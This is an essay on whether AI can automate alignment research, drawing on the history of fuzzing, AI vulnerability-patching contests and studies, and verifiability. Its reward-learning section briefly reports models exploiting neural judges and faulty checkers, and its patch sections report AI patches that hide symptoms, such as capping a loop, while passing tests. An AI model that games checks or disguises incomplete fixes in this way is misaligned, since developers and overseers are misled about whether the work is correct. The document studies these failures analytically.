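# What automated testing in software, mathematics and drug discovery suggests about delegating alignment research to AI

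## Checkable tasks, design and judgment in research

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a system does. Some researchers propose delegating much of this work to AI because human researchers are slow and few, and AI systems that speed up AI development could leave them too little time, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025).

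OpenAI adopted a version of the proposal in 2023. Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of that effort, described the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI would train an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

Researchers in other fields began handing tasks to machines decades ago, starting with the parts a machine could check. Programs searched for inputs that crash other programs and verified proofs line by line, and robots tested chemical compounds in bulk. Each of these is a *checkable subtask*, a piece of work whose result a machine can mark right or wrong quickly and cheaply. The *checker* is whatever does the marking, such as a crash, a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs or a laboratory assay. Research also involves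 *design*, producing the thing itself (a repaired program, a theory, a drug), and *judgment*, which covers choosing problems, deciding whether a test measures what matters and deciding when the evidence is enough. If automation in those fields moved on from checkable subtasks to design and then to judgment, that is some reason to expect the same in alignment, though how strong a reason depends on why automation moved on.

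### Six steps and one bug

Suppose a calendar app shows some appointments an hour late after the clocks change. Dealing with this takes six steps, and most research has the same six.

1. Choose a problem. The team has three hundred open complaints and decides that missed appointments matter more than slow loading.
2. Propose candidates. An engineer lists situations that might trigger the error: an appointment made in winter for a summer date, a weekly meeting that spans the change, an invitation from another time zone.
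3. Check them. A script feeds each situation to the app and compares the displayed hour with the correct one. Software testers call the source of the correct answer a *test oracle*; here a published table of time zones will do.
4. Triage the results, which means sorting them into real or false, serious or minor, new or already known. Forty comparisons fail. Thirty share one cause, six come from a wrong clock on the test machine, three repeat an old report, and one scrambles a hospital's staff rota.
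5. Build the fix. An engineer rewrites the app so that it stores where an appointment takes place and works out the hour from that, instead of storing a fixed distance from Greenwich time.
6. Decide what the whole shows. Every test now passes. The team still has to decide whether the tests cover enough countries, whether to release the new version, and whether one bug of this kind points to others.

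Proposing and checking are the easiest parts to automate, since a program can generate ten thousand unusual appointments overnight and compare each one with the table. Rewriting the app is design work, and picking the complaint and deciding on the release require judgment. Triage falls in between because a program can group similar failures, but how much the hospital's rota matters depends on things outside the code.

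The steps also loop, because a rewritten app is a new candidate that the same script can check. A checker built to find faults can therefore help with design too, but only partly, because many checks are one-sided. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in programming tasks, failing a test is evidence that the program is wrong, while passing means only that none of the tested faults turned up. For example, an app would pass if it showed the right hour for the forty tested appointments and the wrong hour for all the others.

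### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses sudoku as a leading example in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku requires searching through many combinations of digits, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

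Not every task is easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

People can also widen the gap by doing some work in advance. A competition problem in mathematics is trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and code is quick to check once somebody has written good tests. If the tests take time F to write and time c to run once, then checking n candidates takes F/n + c per candidate, which approaches c as n grows. Writing the tests may not save time for a programmer who tries three fixes, but it easily does for a program that tries a hundred thousand, which is one reason machine-made candidates and machine checkers tend to appear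 together.

For much research, nobody has found such a shortcut. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the chain of reasoning before judging it. The paper also claims that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify, which seems too strong as a general rule. New mathematical proofs are valuable and easy to verify, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists them, along with protein folding, among the things people can safely leave to AI.

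That paper's condition for safe automation is that the machine must do the task for less than a worker's wage and the cost of human checking must stay below a set limit. The condition doesn't require anyone to understand how the machine reached its answer. The paper uses the term "shaky verification" for cases where production outpaces checking. One of its examples is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, which chemists could synthesize before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

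### Verifier's law

Wei bases what he calls verifier's law on this asymmetry. He writes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable ...", and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, shown in the table for the calendar bug and the diet.

| Condition | What it requires | Calendar bug | New diet |
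| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes: each appointment has one correct hour | Partly: people weigh lifespan, weight and comfort differently |
| Fast | Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No: it takes years |
| Scalable | Many solutions can go through at once | Yes, with more computers | Barely: each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise | The mark follows real quality closely | As far as the tests reach | Poorly: health varies for many other reasons |
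| Continuous reward | Solutions are easy to rank by how good they are | Yes, by share of tests passed | Yes, by average change in health |

The law is based on how neural networks learn. Training makes many small adjustments to the network, and each one needs a signal about what went well. A checker that meets the five conditions supplies more signal per hour, with less error. The same conditions also help when a system is searching for the answer to a single problem and doesn't need to generalize. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that in effect guesses and checks at enormous scale, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

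Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without objective, fast, scalable and low-noise marking would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks. It supports the claim that AI tends to solve tasks that are easy to check, but gives much less support to the claim that AI struggles with tasks that are hard to check. *Benchmarking real work*, an essay from May 2026, adds that software benchmarks may overstate what AI can do on long projects because they undersample tasks that are hard to evaluate. The wording of verifier's law is also loose, since "proportional" suggests a measurement that nobody has made, and "solvable" allows any checkable problem that AI fails to solve to be dismissed as unsolvable. The law is better described as a useful rule of thumb about where to expect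 progress first.

### From crisp to fuzzy

Leike calls the two ends of the scale *crisp* and *fuzzy*. (The second term is unrelated to *fuzzing*, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs to see which make it fail.) *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Its examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good, as they might about what a research paper implies.

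Fuzzy tasks can be easy. People reliably judge whether a picture shows a bus, although nobody can write down the exact criteria. Problems arise when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the usual situation with fuzzy tasks, in which a true answer exists but the supervisor seldom sees it and has to build *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters.

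Carlsmith divides the same scale by how people evaluate the work. The most clear-cut kind is "number go up" research, where a single figure, such as a model's error in predicting text, measures progress. Normal science, such as physics or biology, comes next. No single number can settle whether an experiment was well conceived or what its results mean, but further experiments tend to resolve such disputes. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, only by thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith considers their record at this "pretty weak". He says alignment research includes all three kinds.

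Choosing a research problem is one of the fuzzier research tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the study counted only judgments they held with strong confidence. On a further selection of 92 pairs with a clear gap in score, researchers matched the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time and the best AI model 60%. The 53% probably understates how much these experts agree, because some of the early disagreement had causes such as a misread proposal, but their initial judgments are still a poor standard for grading answers.

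The scale describes whole tasks, but a single task can combine checkable work with judgment. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even a seemingly crisp task, using one AI system to attack another and expose its failures, requires deciding which behaviors to look for and how to interpret the results. The calendar script involved a smaller judgment of this kind, since someone picked the countries. The label "hard to verify" also covers different kinds of tasks. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a forum post, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects tasks that are merely expensive to verify to be automated much sooner than the rest. That seems right, because more funding can pay for a longer diet trial but can't make people agree on what a good life is.

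### "Followed by" and "caused"

If machines took over checking in a field in one decade and design in the next, the dates are enough to establish that automated design followed automated checking. Saying that automated checking caused automated design means that, without it, automated design would have come later or not at all. Dates can't establish that, because something else may have driven both.

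General progress in AI is the obvious rival explanation. A language model trained on large amounts of text and code might write good repairs even if no one had automated the search for crashes. Checkability is another possible explanation. MIT Sloan noted in 2026 that AI adoption so far has clustered where people can check the output quickly. In those areas, machines might take over both testing and design because the output is easy to check, without either helping the other. A causal claim therefore needs evidence of a specific tool, dataset or training signal that passed from checking to design. Comparing fields that use the same general-purpose models would also help. If automated checking helps design, design should advance faster in fields where a good checker already existed.

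There are three plausible routes. The simplest is that people reuse tools and data. Programmers wrote unit tests (small automatic checks on one part of a program) to catch their own mistakes, and mathematicians used the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle to check their own proofs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now lists all of these among the standard ways to grade a language model's work during training. Fuzzing also has a new use, since *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends applying it to these checkers before training starts. Old records may matter as much as old tools, since a program that writes repairs can be trained on an archive of bugs paired with their repairs.

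A checker can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning a model produces many answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version in which a checking function replaces a learned model of human preferences. Training then seeks to maximize the average of

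v(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where v is the checker's mark for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on this principle, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using a compiler to run answers to programming problems against prepared test cases. Its engineers avoided neural networks as judges of reasoning because they had observed that models learn to exploit them. A fixed checker removes that weakness and keeps another, the wrong answer that passes. In the experiments of *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, realistic faults in checkers for mathematics and code led to behavior that earned high rewards and was seldom correct. Of the three routes this one ties checking to design most tightly, because the checker's marks shape the system that does the designing.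 Carlsmith points to a looser version that needs no training on the marks at all: people who can tell good output from bad can keep adjusting a system until it improves.

The remaining route is pressure on the next bottleneck. Once machines make one step fast, work piles up at the next, and the people there have a reason to automate it. Martin Monperrus, writing in 2026, describes this problem with AI-generated papers, which take minutes to produce and hours to review. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that automated papers need automated verification. This pressure does not supply a method for automating the next step, however, and where that step is fuzzy, the backlog may keep growing.

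Alignment researchers disagree about what limits their progress. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, places the main bottleneck in turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and doubts that AI will replace human judgment in these tasks within 18 months. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic by the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, replies in effect that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering around them would still multiply what the team can do. Both can be right. If decisions of taste take 5% of the hours, automating everything else would speed up the work at most twentyfold, and only those decisions would remain for people to do.

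## Fuzzing and the automatic search for crashes

Fuzzing, the search for generated inputs that make a program fail, is among the oldest checkable subtasks in software. A class project automated it in 1988, but for about three more decades people still wrote the code that connects the fuzzer to the program, triaged the crashes and repaired the faults.

### Miller's experiments

Testers had fed junk to programs before. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces the practice to the 1950s, when programs came on punch cards. Douglas McIlroy, an early developer of the Unix operating system, recalled another case in an email quoted by McVoy (2022). Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, had once given a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, and nobody bothered to fix them.

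One stormy night in the fall of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a telephone line, and the weather added stray characters to his commands. The noise was normal for such lines, but Miller was surprised that it crashed text editors and other basic Unix programs. He offered the puzzle to his graduate class as a project. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter of a textbook Miller co-wrote, three teams tried it and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded.

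A program named fuzz produced a stream of up to 100,000 random characters. A second program imitated a terminal so that the stream could also reach programs designed for a person at a keyboard. A script then ran each Unix utility and checked for a core file, the copy of a program's memory that Unix saves after a crash. The team also counted a hang as a failure, usually after giving the utility five more minutes to recover.

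*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports tests of 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, with only one utility tested on one of the versions. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the tested utilities crashed or hung. The lowest rate, 12 of 49 utilities, was on an IBM version that had gone through commercial product testing.

The team then traced the crashes to their causes by hand. One randomly generated string, !o%8f, crashed a version of the command shell, the program that reads a user's commands. The shell had copied the string into an error message, and the printing routine treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number that hadn't been supplied. Reading the code led the researchers to write a similar string themselves, specifying a number 888,888,888 characters wide, which hung most versions of the shell.

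The first journal they tried sent back harsh reviews, including one suggesting that Miller consider leaving computer science. By Miller's account, the paper had too few equations and too little formal prose for testing research at the time. *Communications of the ACM* found other reviewers and published it in 1990. The paper later won an award, and IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2022) credits it with launching the field.

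Developers did not fix all the crashes that fuzzing found. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995 (*Fuzz Revisited*). Every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant. Miller's group ran the original simple tools again in 2020 and still found many bugs, often of the same types as before.

### The crash as a checker

Crashes are easy to detect because the operating system reports them automatically, usually within a fraction of a second, and people rarely dispute that they happened. But Miller and colleagues counted any run that ended normally as a success, whatever the program printed. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* points out that by this standard, a Java compiler that produced the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. Fuzzing needs no test oracle for the program's output, but it misses every fault that doesn't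 make the program crash or hang.

Fuzzing can also miss faults that normally cause crashes. Some utilities in the 1990 study tried to read memory through a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. A Sun computer stopped them immediately, but on a VAX they kept running with whatever data was at address zero. Another utility, tsort, set aside 50 characters for each word but accepted words of any length. A longer word would spill into neighboring memory, but the program might still finish normally if nothing important was stored there.

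*Sanitizers* make such faults visible by adding checks when a program is compiled, which stop the program as soon as it breaks a rule. AddressSanitizer checks reads and writes of memory, so it would stop tsort at the first character past the end of the reserved space. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025) describes sanitizers as a kind of automatically inserted assertion, a statement that must hold for the program to continue. By default, AddressSanitizer fills only the first 4 kilobytes of newly reserved memory with a warning pattern, and the guide reports that this limit had been hiding bugs.

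Each sanitizer covers one family of faults. Payer's 2026 slides, *From “What The Fuzz?” To “All The Fuzz!”*, recommend AddressSanitizer for memory errors and ThreadSanitizer for timing errors between parallel tasks. The only entry for logic bugs is "Good luck!" A logic bug breaks the implicit rules for how software should work, as when a program shows one customer another customer's bill. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* still described such bugs as rarely triggering the failures that automated tools detect.

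### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random characters have another weakness. Most programs check the format of their input first and reject whatever doesn't fit, so random input mainly tests the code that does the rejecting. Testers can write a generator that produces valid formats, but that takes work for every new program. Coverage-guided fuzzing instead uses the program's own behavior to discover which inputs get further. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool first released in 2013, made the method popular. It works in a loop:

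1. Start with a few example inputs, called seeds. For an image viewer these might be small pictures.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, changing a byte or deleting a stretch.
3. Run the program on the result while added counters record which parts of the code run.
4. Save the input as a finding if the program crashes or hangs. If it reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the seeds. Otherwise throw it away.
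5. Repeat until time runs out.

Suppose a program continues only if its input starts with one particular four-byte constant. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses blindly needs an average of

256⁴ = 4,294,967,296

attempts. At a thousand runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time. When the first byte is right, the program moves on to the second comparison, which counts as new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each byte takes 256 guesses on average, and all four take

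4 × 256 = 1,024

guesses, or about one second. This assumes that every mutation changes the right byte. If the fuzzer picks a byte at random in a 100-byte file, it needs about a hundred times as many guesses, which still takes less than two minutes. The gap widens quickly with the length of the constant. For eight bytes, blind guessing at the same speed would take about 585 million years, while guided guessing would take only twice as long as for four.

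The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, because an input with three correct bytes then reaches no more code than an input with none. Some newer fuzzers deal with this by recording the values the program compares and copying them into the input.

Coverage gives the search partial credit, adding something close to a continuous reward (one of Wei's conditions for verifiability) to a check that otherwise only passes or fails. But coverage is a proxy for finding bugs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding anything. The function divides by zero when one field of the request equals 4,312, and coverage doesn't steer the fuzzer toward that number. Payer complains more generally that researchers have optimized fuzzers for metrics that don't correspond to finding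 vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could exploit.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run coverage-guided fuzzers, combined with sanitizers, on open-source software continuously and for free. Five months later, it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

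*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs quickly and that developers often patched them quickly. Intermittent crashes and runs that exceeded the time limit caused trouble.

How much OSS-Fuzz finds depends heavily on the fuzzers people connect to it. GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139 fuzzers. Some other projects no longer built correctly, so they weren't being fuzzed at all, although their developers may well have believed that Google was protecting them.

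### Why harness writing came first

A fuzzer produces bytes, but much open-source code comes as libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to call. Someone has to write a *harness* (also called a fuzz target), a short program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls the library accepts. To test a library for reading images, the harness might create a decoder, pass it the bytes, decode the image and release the memory. The program that imitated a terminal did a similar job for Miller's students. The fuzzer never reaches functions that no harness calls, however much computing power it has.

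Google divided harness development into five steps: draft the harness, fix errors that stop it from compiling, run it briefly and fix obvious mistakes, run it for longer and triage the crashes, and repair the vulnerabilities. In August 2023 its engineers used a large language model for the first two steps. By January 2024 the model was reliably writing harnesses that reached more code in 160 projects, though for many others it couldn't produce any that worked. By November 2024 the system covered the first four steps, and its harnesses had reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects.

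Those harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. That is far fewer than 11,000, but these projects had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of the vulnerabilities, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. The Hacker News (2024) described it as a write outside the permitted memory, with a medium severity score of 4.3. Google says that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it, though a person might have been able to write one that did.

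Harness writing was the easiest of the three human jobs to hand over because most of it could already be checked automatically. A compiler rejects a faulty draft and prints the reason, which Google's system passed back to the model. A short run exposes obvious mistakes, and the coverage counters show whether the harness reaches any new code. The task also resembles writing unit tests, so Google could include a project's existing tests in the prompt as a guide. Triage and repair can't be checked as thoroughly. A crash doesn't show whether the fault could matter in normal use, and a repair that stops the crash may still break another part of the program.

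Even for harnesses, the check can miss errors. A harness that misuses a library can still compile, and its mistake can cause it to reach new code and crash. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists invalid harnesses among the known failures of language models in fuzzing.

Compilers, coverage counters and crash detection all existed well before 2023, yet people still wrote most harnesses by hand. Language models that could write code made it possible to automate more of this work. In its account, Google describes giving such a model examples and error messages, but doesn't mention training it on fuzzing results. Automated checking therefore helped separate good drafts from bad ones, but the ability to write good drafts came from AI progress outside the field of fuzzing.

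By 2026 a model could set up an entire fuzzing campaign. The security firm Trail of Bits asked an OpenAI model to find a particular class of dangerous bug in zlib, a widely used compression library (*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, 2026). Because zlib had already been thoroughly reviewed, the model decided against reading the code. It instead wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, built versions of the library with sanitizers and assembled the seeds. The firm estimates that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The model used modest judgment in choosing the method, but people had chosen the library and the kind of bug.

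### What people still did in 2026

The zlib model also did some triage. It found a real crash early on, but moved on after working out that a calling program would almost never create the conditions for it. Trail of Bits credits the campaign's success partly to a strict definition of a reportable finding, and warns that without such rules an agent will produce "mountains of noise with high confidence".

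Fuzzing reports need a lot of sorting even though each one starts with a crash, as figures from Project Zero, a security research team at Google, show. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted the reports that a specialized fuzzer filed between April and September 2026 on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The fuzzer filed 316 reports, of which 178 were labeled "vulnerability". After Groß removed duplicates, intended behavior and reports that no fix referred to, 37 vulnerabilities were left. (An AI system that reads new code and writes test cases for suspected flaws found 45 in the same period, and the two sets overlapped only partly.) Google's software groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, so one fault that causes two slightly different crashes can be counted as two. In one case the software filed a report and closed it the same day, most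 likely because a fix for another report had removed the shared cause.

Sorting reports is harder when they don't come with a crash that a machine can reproduce. According to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed the reviewers of a Google reward program until the company stopped accepting reports of that type. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws found by its models, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

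Yu and colleagues observe that most fuzzing frameworks use human experts only to set up the environment at the start and to triage possible bugs at the end. By late 2026, AI systems had begun to do parts of both tasks, but people still chose which projects to test and which findings deserved a developer's time. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach AI-written patches to some of its crash reports, and that Google engineers would review each patch during the trial phase.

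## Automatic repair of software vulnerabilities

Software that patches vulnerabilities automatically dates back at least to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016. Teams built *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that had to find flaws, attack their opponents' software and patch their own without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of DARPA's next such contest, the 2016 systems worked on custom-made programs running on a special operating system. In ordinary open-source projects, people continued to write the fixes, including those for the crashes that OSS-Fuzz reported.

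### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and moved to real open-source software written in C and Java. Teams could now use large language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand and planted them in the code, so that models couldn't reproduce a published fix from their training data.

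A system earned up to two points for an input that crashed a program or caused other detectable misbehavior, and up to six for a patch. The organizers took the build tools and harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, so they already had an automatic check for finding flaws. They tested each patch against all the teams' crash inputs and also required that the program still work.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, taking about two hours per patch. The semifinal figures are from program manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

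The slides and the news release give different percentages for the final because the slides use a total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later reviewed the contest, corrected the total to 63 and updated the release.

| Divided by | Found (54) | Patched (43) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 planted flaws (slides) | 77% | 61% |
| 63 planted flaws (corrected release) | 86% | 68% |
| 54 flaws found | | 80% |

One sentence in the release still gives the share of identified flaws that teams patched as 68%. This is a mistake, because they patched 43 of 54, or 80%. The 80% figure is the most useful for judging whether finding flaws led to fixing them, because it excludes flaws that no system found.

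DARPA also put the cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a patch, a crash input, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking several of these, so the figure isn't the cost of a repair.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 of them, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. That rate, about half, is well below the 80% for planted flaws, though 25 is a small sample.

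### How much the systems relied on fuzzing

All seven systems ran fuzzers in parallel. To test how many of the planted flaws parallel fuzzing could find on its own, Zhang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf parallel fuzzer for up to six hours at a time, under easier conditions than the contest's. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

This fuzzer could find 32 of the 54 flaws that the teams found. The organizers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find so that those challenges would test patching.

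Zhang and colleagues credit most of the additional 22 flaws to language models. One team found several of them after adding almost nothing to its fuzzers except a language model that wrote inputs. Triggering some of the flaws required a well-formed PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes seldom produce. However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to inspect, which narrowed the search.

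The winner, Team Atlanta, combined both methods. Its language models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers and passed on their own failed attempts, which the fuzzers could then mutate into something that worked. The fuzzers sent back information about which code they had reached. The logs are too incomplete to credit each discovery to one technique. Reliability also decided much of the result, because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran only the standard techniques, but ran them reliably, would have finished in the top three. (Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of the winning team.)

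The crash inputs that fuzzers produced to show flaws also served as tests for repairs. Every system drafted a patch, rebuilt the program and ran the crash input again, then revised the patch if the program still crashed. Four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unpatched because no system had triggered them. Three teams allowed patches without a crash input, but they limited the number and delayed submitting them to reduce the risk of penalties for bad patches. One team waited at least 45 minutes, another until half the time for the challenge had passed, and the third until 30 minutes before the deadline. Three of the 11 patches that DARPA first reported for real flaws were made without a crash input.

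The systems used crashes found by automated checking directly in designing patches, but this explains only part of the change. The 2016 systems could also find crashes, but they patched only purpose-built programs. The 2025 patches came from general-purpose language models, which AI companies had developed for many other uses.

### Why a blocked crash is a weak check

A single crash is enough to prove that a program has a flaw. A repair has to meet a much broader standard. If P is the original program and P′ the repaired one, then

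- for every harmful input x, P′ must handle x safely, and
- for every other input x, P′(x) must equal P(x).

Running the original crash input again tests the first condition for one value of x and doesn't test the second at all.

A patch can stop a crash without correctly fixing the program. The Unix utility tsort, for example, set aside space for 50 characters per word but accepted longer words. Suppose a fuzzer crashes it with a 60-character word. One patch rejects words of exactly 60 characters, another rejects all words over 20 characters, and a third measures each word and sets aside enough memory for it. All three stop the crash, but the first leaves the flaw in place for words of 61 characters, and the second rejects words that used to work.

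A project's own tests miss many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI patching agents the crash inputs for the planted flaws. For each proposed patch, they checked automatically whether the program compiled, the crash was gone and the functional tests passed. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed all these checks. They rejected 20 of the 53 (38%) by Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 26 of the 57 (46%) by an agent specialized in security. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so the rejection rates may be lower for newer models.

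Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent would cap the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing the reason the loop never ended. Another patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colors along the edges of pictures, which no functional test checked. The manual review took two person-weeks.

In the contest, Team Atlanta's patches were correct 84% of the time, while two other teams' patches were correct 32% and 23% of the time. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crash inputs, fuzz the patched program again for a few minutes, or have a language model criticize the patch. Fuzzing covers more harmful inputs than replaying one crash, but it would still miss the picture with the wrong colors, because drawing it causes no crash.

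The largest test of AI patches in 2026 came from a company that makes a password manager. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) took six recently disclosed flaws whose fixes required changes in several places in the code. Two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, each made 540 attempts per flaw, with instructions that varied in how accurately they described the cause and the right fix. That made 6,480 attempts. The company excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch, leaving 6,080:

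- 26.0% fixed the flaw and left the rest of the program's behavior alone.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input along with the malicious kind.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both.

1Password had predicted a success rate above 67%. Giving the models only correct information raised the share of full fixes to 31%, and giving them incorrect information lowered it to 15%. Even with a correct diagnosis, the models usually failed to produce a full fix.

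More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. In one case, the right repair was to replace an unsafe component with a restricted version, but both models often filtered certain characters out of its input instead. The filter blocked the malicious input the model had seen, but a different input might still reach the component.

The 26% is consistent with the AI Cyber Challenge's 80%. The contest counted a flaw as patched if any of seven systems succeeded, whereas 1Password counted every attempt separately. 1Password also picked flaws with complicated fixes, so its rate is a poor guide to ordinary ones. After publication, critics objected that the default settings and cost limits had held the models back, and 1Password accepts that these may have limited the results. Anthropic responded that patches need to be tested by running the software, with human experts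 still making the final review.

Each attempt cost $2 to $3, including automatic validation. 1Password left out the cost of confirming that a patch closes the flaw completely and preserves the program's intended behavior. That cost is likely to be the larger one for a project that receives hundreds of patches.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports how far the open-source findings had got by May 22:

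1. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws.
2. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.
3. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 to be real (91%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical.
4. Anthropic disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, the people who look after each project.
5. Maintainers patched 75 of the 530.

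Some maintainers had asked for reports without a prior human check, and for those reports Anthropic relied on the model's own severity rating, so the 530 aren't a subset of the 1,587.

The number of candidates fell most at human review, where 4,450 that the model had rated serious had not yet been reviewed. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures.

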